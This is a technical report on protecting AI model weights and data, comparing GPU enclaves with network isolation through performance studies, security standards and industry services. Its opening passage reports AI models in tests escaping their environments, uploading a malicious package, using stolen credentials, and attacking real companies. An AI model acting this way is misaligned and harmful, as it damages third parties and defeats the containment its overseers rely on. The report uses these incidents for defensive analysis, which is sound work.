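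In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data.

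An enclave would not have prevented these incidents. It would have kept the host from reading or altering the models' work, but the attacks came from the models, over a connection the network allowed. An attestation report would correctly have shown genuine hardware running the expected software. An enclave might have delayed the discovery, because Anthropic found the incidents by searching test transcripts, which it would have had only if the software inside the enclave exported them.

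Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. It says checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring logs during the tests would have revealed the problem sooner. An operator could automate part of this with a program that tries to contact an outside address from inside the environment and cancels the test if the connection succeeds.

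Correct settings would not have been enough in OpenAI's case, because its models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test environment for capable models therefore needs monitoring even when its isolation appears to work.

### Which attackers does each control stop?

The table applies when both controls work as intended on current hardware. "Network isolation" here means a firewall and a strict egress limit around a service that still responds to users.

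| Attacker or fault | GPU enclave | Network isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder who controls the hypervisor | Stopped from reading or altering data | Hindered: copying the weights out takes longer |
| Dishonest data-centre administrator | Stopped, without physical access to the memory | Untouched if the administrator also runs the network |
| Intruder in a management controller | Stopped from reading data | Hindered if the management network is separate |
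| Technician who taps the memory and controls the host | Untouched: Intel and AMD exclude this attack | Untouched |
| User who exploits a bug in the serving software | Untouched | Hindered for weights, untouched for prompts |
| Supplier of a poisoned library | Untouched | Hindered: the malicious code needs a way out |
| Employee who can approve software or change the key policy | Untouched | Hindered if someone else controls the network |
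| Employee who carries out a drive | Stopped if readable weights exist only in enclaves | Untouched |
| Agent that tries a forbidden connection | Untouched | Stopped |
| Agent that misuses a permitted connection | Untouched | Hindered only by the limit on volume |
| Competitor who copies the model through its answers | Untouched | Untouched |
| Data-centre company that records traffic size and timing | Untouched | Untouched |
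| Anyone who can cut the power | Untouched | Untouched |

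## What do enclaves cost in speed and in operation?

A well-tuned enclave slows an AI service by a few percent, but an untuned one can slow it by more than a third. The delay comes from sending commands to the GPU, copying data between it and the CPU, and encrypting traffic between GPUs. The GPU itself calculates at almost full speed in both cases. Operators also lose some of their usual tools and have more maintenance to do.

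### Eight B200s with and without protection

Asad and Grunseid made the most detailed measurements of current hardware, on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so benefits from low overhead figures, but they report bad results as well as good ones. They ran each job twice on the same host, with the same disks and GPUs, once using a confidential virtual machine and the GPUs' confidential mode, and once with both switched off. The difference between the two runs is the overhead of the whole enclave.

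| Job | Cost of the enclave |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on four GPUs | About 1.5% of throughput |
| Answering requests on eight GPUs | About 3% of throughput |
| Answering requests on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% of throughput |
| Answering requests on one GPU, untuned software | 35 to 39% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% more time per step |

Throughput is the number of tokens the service produces per second. A developer that needs 100 ordinary servers would need about 103 if enclaves reduced throughput by 3 percent, but 164 if they reduced it by 39 percent.

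The four- and eight-GPU results are medians of five runs on MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters that uses 6 billion of them for each token. A model that uses more parameters per token may give different results, so the developer should test its own model.

### A charge for every command

Sending the GPU one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Asad and Grunseid attribute the extra 12 microseconds to the encrypted command channel.

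To see how this adds up, they wrote a program that imitates a language model working on eight answers at once. In each step, the model adds one token to every answer. The program sends 181 commands per step: five matrix multiplications for each of 36 layers, plus a final one. The expected delay is:

*181 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms*

The step actually took 3.7 milliseconds longer, and Asad and Grunseid do not explain the 1.5 milliseconds beyond the formula's estimate. They call 12 microseconds per command a minimum, and they measured about 31 on a virtual machine with eight GPUs. The observed delay averages 20.5 microseconds per command, so the formula gives the right order of magnitude but not the exact delay.

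Most of the delay disappears if the program records the whole step as a CUDA graph, a fixed sequence that the CPU can start with one command:

| How the program sends the step | Without protection | With protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command at a time | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 times |
| As one graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 times |

In practice, serving software rarely achieves this. The widely used program vLLM splits its recording at every attention layer, where the model relates each token to earlier ones, and still sends about 185 commands per step. With a 9-billion-parameter model and eight requests at a time, its throughput fell 33 percent, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Handling more requests at once reduces the loss, because each step takes longer while the number of commands stays about the same.

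### Copies that hold up the GPU

After each step, the serving program copies the new tokens from the GPU to the CPU. It normally starts the next step while the copy is under way. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program, so the GPU sits idle until the next step starts.

This explains the worst result in the first table. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B, a small model, on the standard version of SGLang, another serving program. With 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57 percent of the time instead of 74 percent. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. The "under 1%" result comes from a 72-billion-parameter model with the patch, so it can't be compared directly with the 39 percent. Even with the patch, the loss reached 6.5 percent for one combination of prompt and answer length.

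Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, attribute more of the slowdown to copies and none to commands. They work at Phala, another confidential-computing company, and tested the B300. In their main example, vLLM made six small copies to the GPU per step, and each took about 1.4 milliseconds longer in confidential mode. These delays account for roughly 8 of the 8.7 milliseconds lost per step.

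The two explanations are compatible. Yin and Wang handled 128 requests at once, so their steps were much longer, and 185 commands at 12 microseconds each would explain only a quarter of their delay. Changing one setting to turn off vLLM's background scheduling recovered 57 percent of their lost throughput. Without protection, the same change slows the service down, so a developer that moves a well-tuned service into an enclave has to tune it again.

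### A charge for every byte between GPUs

Encryption reduces the speed of NVLink by 10 to 18 percent, depending on how the GPUs send the data. How much this slows a service depends on the share of time its GPUs spend exchanging results. They exchange a lot while processing a prompt, because they handle many tokens together, and much less while generating the answer one token at a time.

Enclaves therefore reduce speed proportionally more when answers are short. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4 percent for 256-token answers and 1.1 percent for 2,048-token answers. Each figure comes from a single run, and runs vary by about two percentage points, but the gap between the figures is much larger than that. The enclave will slow the service more if the hospital wants a one-line classification of each patient note than if it wants a full summary.

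The developer can reduce this overhead by splitting each layer across fewer GPUs. MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs reached 94 percent of its eight-GPU throughput, so the other four added encrypted traffic but little speed. A trillion-parameter model needs at least six B200s, so the developer can remove fewer GPUs.

Training slows down more in an enclave because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step. For a 41-billion-parameter model, the enclave lengthened each step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or about 13 percent. With 8-bit numbers, which make the calculations faster, it added 24 percent because encrypted traffic took up a larger share of the shorter step.

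Earlier estimates for training were far worse. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that protection made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for the language model GPT-2 XL. NVIDIA had not yet released the drivers for such training, so they imitated the encryption in software on the GPUs. They counted the encryption and decryption operations each GPU performs per training step:

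*4k(n − 1)*

Here *n* is the number of GPUs and *k* is the number of times they combine their updates per step. GPT-2 XL combined them 142 times per step, which required 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Sending fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown to about threefold. Blackwell's built-in NVLink encryption has made these figures out of date, but they show how much the slowdown depends on the hardware.

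### Loading a model

Weights have to cross the encrypted PCIe link once, at start-up. At the 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for large transfers, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes takes about 18 seconds, compared with under 4 seconds without protection. They also report an encrypted speed of 3.5 gigabytes per second elsewhere in the paper, which would mean 52 seconds. One processor core handles the encryption for each GPU, so extra threads do not speed up loading, but several GPUs can load at the same time.

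Software can make loading a model much slower than the link requires. Yin and Wang found that vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model in confidential mode. A loader they designed for that mode took 8.4 seconds with its encrypted channels already set up.

Slower model loading hardly affects a service that loads its model once a week, but it matters much more if one GPU has to switch between models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had a single H100 swap three models in and out as requests arrived. With a limit of 40 seconds per request, it answered about 70 percent of requests in time without confidential computing and 50 percent with it.

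### Why published figures differ so widely

The table converts each study's results to the same measure, the share of unprotected throughput that the enclave costs.

| Study | Hardware | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (2024) | One H100 or H200 | Single requests to three models | 0 to 9% |
| Chrapek and colleagues (2025) | One H100 | 7-billion-parameter model | 4 to 8% |
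| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues (2025) | One H100 | Three models swapped in and out | 31 to 41% |
| Schambach and colleagues (2026) | One H200 | 8-billion-parameter model, short texts | 26 to 39% |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | One H100 | 7- and 30-billion-parameter models | 10 to 17% |
| Yin and Wang (2026) | B300 | Several models | 1 to 28% |
| NVIDIA (2026) | B300 | 397-billion-parameter model | 1 to 7.5% |

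Some of the disagreement comes from how the percentages are calculated. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured a fall in throughput from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second. They report this as 17.7 percent because they divide the difference by the lower number, but the loss is 15 percent of the original throughput. Schambach and colleagues report 35 to 63 percent and appear to have used the same method, since their throughput and delay figures are consistent only if they did.

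The slowdown depends more on the size of the job. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found almost no slowdown for a 70-billion-parameter model on the H100, but that model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second. Each step took about 400 milliseconds, so a delay of a few milliseconds made little difference. Schambach and colleagues used a small, heavily optimised model and texts of 128 tokens, so the same delay took up a large share of each step. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that the slowdown shrank from about 8 to 4 percent as they increased the number of requests and the length of the prompts.

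Faster GPUs lose a larger percentage of their speed, because they shorten the calculation but not the delays around it. In Yin and Wang's tests, the same software and workload lost about 10 percent on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26 percent on the much faster B300. The small losses on Hopper may therefore not carry over to newer hardware without further tuning.

NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, and its own table shows losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent with patched software. These figures are consistent with Asad and Grunseid's results for tuned software. A developer that rents an H100 and runs standard software should expect results closer to those of Wang and colleagues at Mozilla, who tested a Google Cloud server and suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity.

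Averages can also hide a sudden slowdown near full load. The larger model Wang and colleagues tested reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 without it. At 32 requests, the typical user waited 20.8 seconds for the first token in confidential mode, compared with 2.9 seconds without it.

### What remains unmeasured

Confidential computing slows traffic between servers the most. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work on Hopper in which transfers between confidential virtual machines reached only 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without protection. The 10 to 13 percent overhead for training on Blackwell applies only within one server.

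Attestation also adds time at start-up. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for the CPU's and GPU's reports together, but their verifier ran on the same server and had Intel's certificates stored locally, so the figure excludes the added delay of checks over the internet. NVIDIA points out that attestation usually happens once, at start-up, and does not delay individual requests. A service that attests every new connection would incur this delay more often.

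All three Blackwell studies used Intel processors, so they do not show how enclaves perform with AMD's SEV-SNP. Wang and colleagues report only average and median delays, which give little information about the slowest requests.

### Running an enclave from day to day

Developers find slow code with profilers, which record what the GPU is doing at each moment. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, stops recording GPU activity in confidential mode because the recording could leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid had to switch the GPU to a debug mode to trace individual commands. They left those runs out of their speed results because debug mode slows the GPU.

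NVIDIA also restricts precise timers to prevent leaks, and the usual timing function can return negative durations. Some AI libraries time several versions of a calculation and keep the fastest, so incorrect timings may lead them to keep a slow one. A patch makes these libraries use a different clock.

Faults are also harder to trace. After some jobs, Asad and Grunseid's GPUs ran slowly while appearing fully busy, and only a restart fixed them. Because of this, one early test showed a 16 percent loss when the true figure was 2 percent. Much of the software is closed source, as Gu and colleagues found, so the developer often depends on NVIDIA for a diagnosis. The developer may also depend on the data-centre company, because some of the software runs on the host. A fault in one such program, which manages NVLink connections, prevented Yin and Wang from finishing their eight-GPU test.

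Each driver or firmware update requires more testing, a revised attestation policy and a restart. Reference values can also lag behind the hardware. Schambach and colleagues skipped the checks on some of the H200's measurements because their verifier did not recognise them. In production, the developer would have to choose between accepting an incomplete check and waiting to use the new GPU.

Confidential computing also narrows the choice of equipment. For Hopper's eight-GPU mode, NVIDIA lists two hypervisors and one Linux distribution, Ubuntu, in a specific version for each make of processor. The Google Cloud option that Wang and colleagues tested offers a single H100. Older, cheaper GPUs such as the A100 have no confidential mode.

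For small jobs, a confidential virtual machine without a GPU can be cheaper. Chrapek and colleagues found that, at 2025 cloud prices, a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a protected Intel processor for a 7-billion-parameter model. The Intel processor's cost advantage disappeared at about 128 simultaneous requests or with longer prompts.

### The running costs of an isolated network

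A firewall at the edge of a network does not slow the GPUs behind it. Isolation mainly adds work for staff, and stricter isolation adds more. On a fully disconnected network, someone has to download each security update elsewhere, check it and carry it in, so known flaws stay unpatched for longer. Engineers cannot log in from home to repair a failed server, so the developer needs people on site at all hours or has to accept longer outages.

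Research slows down most, because researchers constantly need new libraries, datasets and results from other teams. An enclave that adds 10 percent to a ten-day training run delays it by one day. If staff need two days to check and carry in each new library, a project that needs five of them one after another loses ten days. Teams can reduce the wait by planning ahead, for example by keeping a collection of approved libraries inside the network, but someone then has to update them.

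## What do security standards and existing services combine?

RAND's 2024 report and the draft SL5 Standard of 2026, which builds on it, are the two most demanding documents on protecting model weights, and both call for enclaves and network isolation together. Official texts from 2026 also include confidential computing but give much less detail on how to combine it with isolation. Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services on protected hardware and build some of the limits on outgoing data into the protected software.

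### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and then defined five levels by the attackers that a system should stop:

| Level | A system that ... | Attackers RAND has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | Hobbyists, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups that make little effort on this target |
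| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

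RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the other levels, but summaries often omit this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, for example, describe SL4 and SL5 as levels for systems that "can withstand" theft attempts by such attackers, which is a stronger claim than RAND makes.

RAND's security levels concern only the theft of model weights, and RAND explicitly excludes the model's integrity and availability. The levels also don't cover the privacy of prompts, so a service could reach SL4 and still let its own staff read the hospital's patient notes.

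Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Confidential computing first appears at SL4, where RAND asks for it "when available" and sets conditions:

- The enclave must resist physical attacks.
- A key generated inside the enclave, and stored only there, must encrypt the weights.
- The enclave must run only signed code that someone has specified and audited in advance, and that code may output nothing except the model's response.

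RAND noted in 2024 that GPU confidential computing did not meet the first condition, and the hardware the developer can rent still does not. The second condition is also stricter than common practice. A developer that keeps the key in a separate key service does not literally meet it, although a key service that runs in its own enclave comes close.

### Isolation at SL4 and SL5

At SL4, the developer may keep weights only in setups that are physically separate from the outside world, except for a few defined connections. Each connection must pass through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. RAND also recommends that hardware cap total output. It suggests a yearly limit of 5 percent of the size of the weights, but says that setting the right figure needs more research.

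This limit is very low. For a terabyte of weights, it allows 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of 12.7 kilobits per second. That would serve about 4,600 people who each receive ten pages of text a day. A thief who compressed the weights to 125 gigabytes would need two and a half years to get them out, even using the whole allowance.

RAND doubts that a standard cloud service can meet these requirements. It considers any cloud arrangement insufficient unless the developer's hardware is in at least a dedicated room. The rented server would therefore not meet SL4 even if its enclave had no flaws.

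For SL5, RAND recommends keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. It has no existing solution for those copies, so it recommends developing a device like a hardware security module, but with an interface made for machine learning. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

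RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. An enclave and an isolated network provide at most two layers, half the number needed for SL4.

The experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. But they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. The cheap interposer attacks of 2025 came after they gave that opinion, and make RAND's condition about physical attacks look well chosen.

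### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues, who belong to a task force at a US non-profit, turn RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements in the SL5 Standard. Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants American AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, with the goal of having them ready by 2028 or 2029.

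The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The attacker has expertise years ahead of public knowledge and can use access that its state has built up over decades.

The model that Thiergart and colleagues consider is also unusual. It is the best model of a company close to automating its own AI research, and it is worth more for internal work than for sale to customers. Strict isolation is much easier to accept for such a model because it mainly exchanges experiments and results with other machines in the same company. A chat service has to send answers to the public constantly.

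### An air-gapped network with a stricter zone inside

The standard forbids any connection between the protected network and outside networks. The protected network can still cover several sites, joined by encrypted lines. Each line needs two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", smaller zones inside this network. Each enclave must fit within one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Only tested and signed code may run there, and researchers may not write and run code interactively. Experiments designed by a model run in a confined environment elsewhere on the protected network.

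Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within the physical limit on data leaving these zones. Software inside the zone can remove a model's intermediate reasoning before it sends an answer, or combine many results into a summary. A strong model could also send out only a high-level plan for a weaker model outside the zone to carry out. The limit is meant to hold even if every other defence fails, but Thiergart and colleagues note that it works only while the weights are much larger than the output the company needs. Otherwise, the company needs other controls.

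These rules may make training across several sites impossible, because the sites would have to exchange far more data than the limit allows. One speculative alternative is to carry updates between buildings once a day on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether anyone can secure a long-distance line against such an attacker.

### What the standard asks of AI chips

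The network rules do not replace protection on the chip. The standard also requires the accelerators (GPUs and similar AI chips) in these zones to protect the weights from a compromised host. NVIDIA's current GPUs meet only some of these requirements:

| Requirement | NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|
| Prove identity and firmware with a key the host cannot reach | Met |
| Control access to the chip's own memory, whatever the host does | Partly met: the GPU has a firewall but depends on the processor's enclave |
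| Encrypt traffic between chips | Met by the B200 for up to eight GPUs; not met by the H100's eight-GPU mode |
| Resist tampering wherever data are unencrypted | Not met: NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
| Run only signed code, including the programs that do the calculations | Partly met: the GPU checks its firmware, but the virtual machine chooses the programs |

Thiergart and colleagues single out Blackwell's reliance on the processor's enclave for memory isolation and code checking, which are not under the GPU's own control. Whoever controls the virtual machine also controls the GPU, even if, as NVIDIA could reply, the firewall is part of the GPU's hardware. Attacks such as Mior make this dependence a practical concern.

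In the standard's solution, the processor would only forward data it could not read. The weights would arrive encrypted from their origin, and only the accelerator would have the key. The accelerator would block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt its results before restoring access. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, works similarly and also has firmware check that operations run in an approved order. On such a chip, a break in the processor's enclave should no longer expose the weights.

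Nobody can add these features to a finished chip, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to press manufacturers for them while new chips are still being designed. They also want buyers to test a sample of chips from each delivery to confirm that the host cannot read the chips' memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

The document is a preliminary draft and is not binding. Its acknowledgments include security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it states that a mention does not imply endorsement. Its requirements are what the task force thinks would stop the most capable states, and no company has demonstrated a system that meets these requirements.

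### Official texts from 2026

The US standards agency NIST published two relevant drafts in 2026. One of them, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers the computing environment of AI data centres in general and was open for comments until 25 September. It describes a "trust dilemma" between users, model owners and data-centre operators, the same three parties as in the example of the rented server.

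Guo and Tomlinson suggest combining confidential computing with zero trust, an approach in which every user, device and program must continuously prove its identity and permissions, even inside the company's own network. They discuss stricter isolation only for particular cases, saying that data centres sometimes need an air gap to keep training data untainted and legally compliant, and that some high-security sites can limit the rate of traffic in and out.

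The draft gives confidential computing one short paragraph and is too optimistic about it. Guo and Tomlinson write that it "ensures" that data stay isolated from data-centre operators, but Intel and AMD do not promise that much when an operator can open the server. The draft also leaves the security of buildings, staff and the supply chain to a separate NIST project. That division is reasonable for NIST, but a developer should not rely on this draft alone, because an enclave's security depends on the security of its site.

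The law firm Wiley Rein says in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft is voluntary for private companies but may not remain voluntary in practice. Earlier NIST publications became conditions of US government contracts.

NIST's other draft, IR 8320E, is narrower. In it, Bartock and colleagues describe a prototype that runs an encrypted AI model on sample health data in a rented confidential virtual machine. Like EnclaveX, the prototype releases the model's key only after successful attestation. None of its four stages restricts the network. They call the prototype "only one possible way" to solve the problem, so a supplier cannot cite the draft as an official requirement for enclaves. They are more careful than Guo and Tomlinson about what an enclave achieves, saying it greatly reduces the risk from privileged software when the platform is patched and attestation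 has confirmed its configuration.

In Europe, the standards body ETSI has published a technical specification, TS 104 033, titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026). When it announced the document in June, ETSI (2026) called it a systematic security baseline for platforms that train and run AI models. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the specification's mechanisms include confidential computing, isolation of accelerator resources, and encryption of models and datasets in storage and in transit. A customer that cites the specification in a contract should still name confidential computing and ask for attestation reports, since a general claim of conformity does not show which mechanisms protect a particular model.

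| Text | Status | Enclaves | Network controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL4 and SL5 | Research report | Asked for when available | Asked for as well |
| SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues | Preliminary draft | Required protections on the chip itself | Required as well |
| SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson | Draft, voluntary | Suggested | Zero trust beside enclaves; air gaps and rate limits at some sites |
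| IR 8320E, by Bartock and colleagues | Draft | Described through one prototype | Not among the prototype's stages |
| TS 104 033, by ETSI | Published specification | Included among its mechanisms | Secured communication between protected environments |

### A design for confidential inference

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design showing how a developer could serve a model from enclaves. They distinguish two goals that a developer can pursue separately.

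One goal is to protect the user's data. The hospital should get the equivalent of an end-to-end encrypted connection to the model, so that no other program on the server can read or change its prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend, as an optional measure, letting the user audit what the software does with the data. Without an audit, the hospital is protected from the data-centre company but still has to trust the developer, whose software could save every patient note.

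The other goal is to protect the model from whoever runs the hardware. This would let the developer run its model in another company's cloud, at a small site close to users, or on a customer's premises. For models that need SL4 or above, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest sealing the weights from the start of training, so that even the developer cannot access them directly.

How the design works depends on the chip. If the accelerator has its own protection, the key can be available only inside the accelerator, so the processor needs no enclave. The SL5 Standard calls for this arrangement. Alternatively, an enclave on the processor can decrypt the data and re-encrypt it for the accelerator, as on the H100.

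If the accelerator has no such protection, the developer can attach it to an enclave on the processor and treat it as an extension of that enclave. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips would need this approach.

A small trusted loader can limit how much software sees readable data, an idea Anthropic described in its own post about the project. Most of the code in an AI service schedules requests and moves data, which it can do while the data are encrypted. The loader runs in a protected virtual machine, decrypts the data and passes them to the accelerator. It starts only programs that the developer's secure build system has signed. An attacker who takes over the large scheduling program would find only ciphertext, and auditors could concentrate on the loader. But the loader does not make the signed programs safe, and anyone who controls the build system can sign a harmful one.

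The design is a set of principles for future systems, and its publication does not show that Anthropic serves Claude this way. It covers only answering requests and treats the accelerator as a single device. It therefore leaves out training and the security of links between accelerators, both of which are important for the largest models.

### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple, Meta and Google have built large consumer services in this area. Apple opened Private Cloud Compute to users in October 2024, for requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 and first used it to summarise unread WhatsApp messages. Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 for features on its Pixel phones.

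These services pursue only the first of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's two goals. They aim to keep users' data from the company's own staff and from intruders. In each case, one company controls the model, the servers and the network, so there is no separate model owner to protect. The table is based on the companies' own descriptions from when they introduced the services.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
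|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Servers with Apple's own chips | TPUs, with enclaves on AMD processors | Confidential virtual machines, with GPUs in confidential mode |
| What outsiders can examine | A public log of all production software, and the software images | A technical brief and an outside security review | A third-party log of software fingerprints, and the software images |
| Staff access | No remote command line or debugging tools | Administrators cut off from running workloads | No remote command line, even from the host |

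Only Meta's service is a GPU enclave, here meaning a confidential virtual machine that drives a protected GPU. It therefore has the known weaknesses of that combination, and its attested connection was among those vulnerable to relay attacks.

Apple runs a reduced operating system on the whole server instead of splitting the machine between a hostile host and a protected guest, and the chip starts only software that Apple has approved. To guard against tampering in the supply chain, Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, fits a switch that detects opening, and checks the server again when it reaches the data centre. These measures address the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude, although users have to trust Apple and its outside observer to carry them out.

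Google's service resembles the approach for accelerators without their own enclave. It combines protected AMD processors with a hardened TPU platform. The two check each other's attestation before exchanging data.

All three companies also restrict what can leave the protected software. Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging and can export only the types of log entries and metrics that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance. Meta uses a filter that lets through only approved log lines. An ordinary firewall could impose similar limits, but the company's administrators could change its rules without users noticing. When the limit is part of the software image, changing it alters the image's measurement, and the user's device can refuse to connect.

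The services also send requests through relays run by other companies, which hide the user's internet address from Apple, Google or Meta. Neither an enclave nor a firewall provides this protection. Hiding the address makes it hard for an attacker who has tampered with one server to steer a particular person's requests to it. The hospital in the earlier example would gain less, because a business customer normally has to identify itself and its patient notes may name the patients.

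Users still depend heavily on the company. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's system and concluded that it limits the exposure of users' data well, unless Google as an organisation decides otherwise. Apple's and Meta's users depend on those companies in the same way, because each company also supplies the software on the user's device that checks the attestation. A company that wanted to read the data could ship an update that skips the check, and only someone who examined that update would find out.

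## When should enclaves complement network isolation, and can they replace it?

A developer needs an enclave when people it does not fully trust run the host, and network isolation when its own software, staff or models could send data out. Both conditions usually apply to the most valuable models. An enclave can replace part of network isolation, mainly by keeping out other customers and the host's administrators, but it cannot limit outgoing data, contain hostile code or physically secure a building.

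### The case for relying on the enclave

If the hardware works as promised, everything outside the protected area handles only ciphertext, so the developer hardly needs to care who runs the network around its server. *Confidential computing* (2025), a brief from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), comes close to this view. It argues that the cloud provider "fundamentally has no way of accessing the data" and therefore bears no responsibility for a compromise. It recommends the technique for security-critical applications wherever it is affordable.

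Full isolation is also poorly suited to AI services. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) points out that the organisations behind the web's root certificates can keep their most valuable keys off the internet permanently. Model weights, however, are useful mainly online, where customers can send them requests. RAND likewise says that this need for constant availability limits how far a company can isolate a commercial model. An enclave avoids this problem because it works on a connected server.

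But the Swiss brief dates from May 2025, months before the cheap interposer attacks on server memory. In October, ANSSI advised customers not to rely on confidential computing against a hostile provider, and hardware flaws were only part of its reasoning. The provider often supplies the firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine and the virtual TPM, a program that stores measurements of what the machine loads next. Customers often cannot inspect or replace either. ANSSI therefore judged that no cloud service then available let customers verify the whole start-up, and that a rogue administrator could use any gap to insert code.

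*What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't*, a post on the Unmitigated Risk blog, explains that confidential computing's flaws matter most when the attacker has plenty of resources and privileged access, as the cloud provider it is meant to keep out does. Relying on enclaves alone works against a curious administrator or an ordinary intruder on the host, but not against a determined provider. It also doesn't address leaks through approved software.

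### The case for owning the site

A developer that owns the building, servers and network has no outside provider to exclude. OpenMetal, which sells private cloud servers, says private infrastructure "eliminates third-party trust dependencies". For this developer, an enclave would guard against its own administrators, but it would require closed firmware, attestation policies and frequent updates.

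OpenMetal has an obvious interest in making that claim, which goes too far. A company that supplies private servers is a third party, as are the chip manufacturers and software developers. OpenMetal's pitch also includes attestation, so even it does not argue for isolation alone.

ANSSI says a customer that distrusts its provider should first move to one it trusts, or to dedicated hardware in a controlled building, and can then add enclaves. Guards can protect against the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models, and the enclaves can stop an intruder who has stolen an administrator's account.

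Complexity can still be a reason not to use enclaves. ANSSI calls confidential computing very difficult to use securely and recommends it only when the expected benefit exceeds the development cost. A small team with a model of modest value will probably gain more from a well-run firewall than from an attestation policy it doesn't have time to maintain.

### The case for using both

In its 2024 statement, OpenAI asks for both enclaves and network isolation, and advises designers to assume that individual controls will fail. Thiergart and colleagues also require both, and RAND does so at its highest security levels. Their case depends on the two controls failing for different reasons. An enclave might fail because of a flaw in AMD's firmware, and isolation might fail because an engineer left a connection open.

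Suppose, for illustration, that the enclave fails in 5 percent of years and network isolation fails in 10 percent. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent of years.

Now suppose there is also a 2 percent chance each year of a common cause, such as one administrator or supplier able to defeat both controls. The chance that both fail is then:

*P = c + (1 − c)en = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 2.5%*

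Here *c* is the chance of the common cause, *e* is the chance that the enclave fails by itself, and *n* is the chance that isolation fails by itself. The result is five times the figure for independent failures, and the common cause accounts for about four fifths of the result.

| Assumption | Both fail in a given year | Both fail in at least one of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No common cause | 0.5% | 5% |
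| Common cause of 2% | 2.5% | 22% |
| The same, with the enclave's own failures halved | 2.2% | 20% |
| The same as the second row, with the common cause halved | 1.5% | 14% |

With these numbers, removing half of the common causes helps far more than making the enclave twice as reliable.

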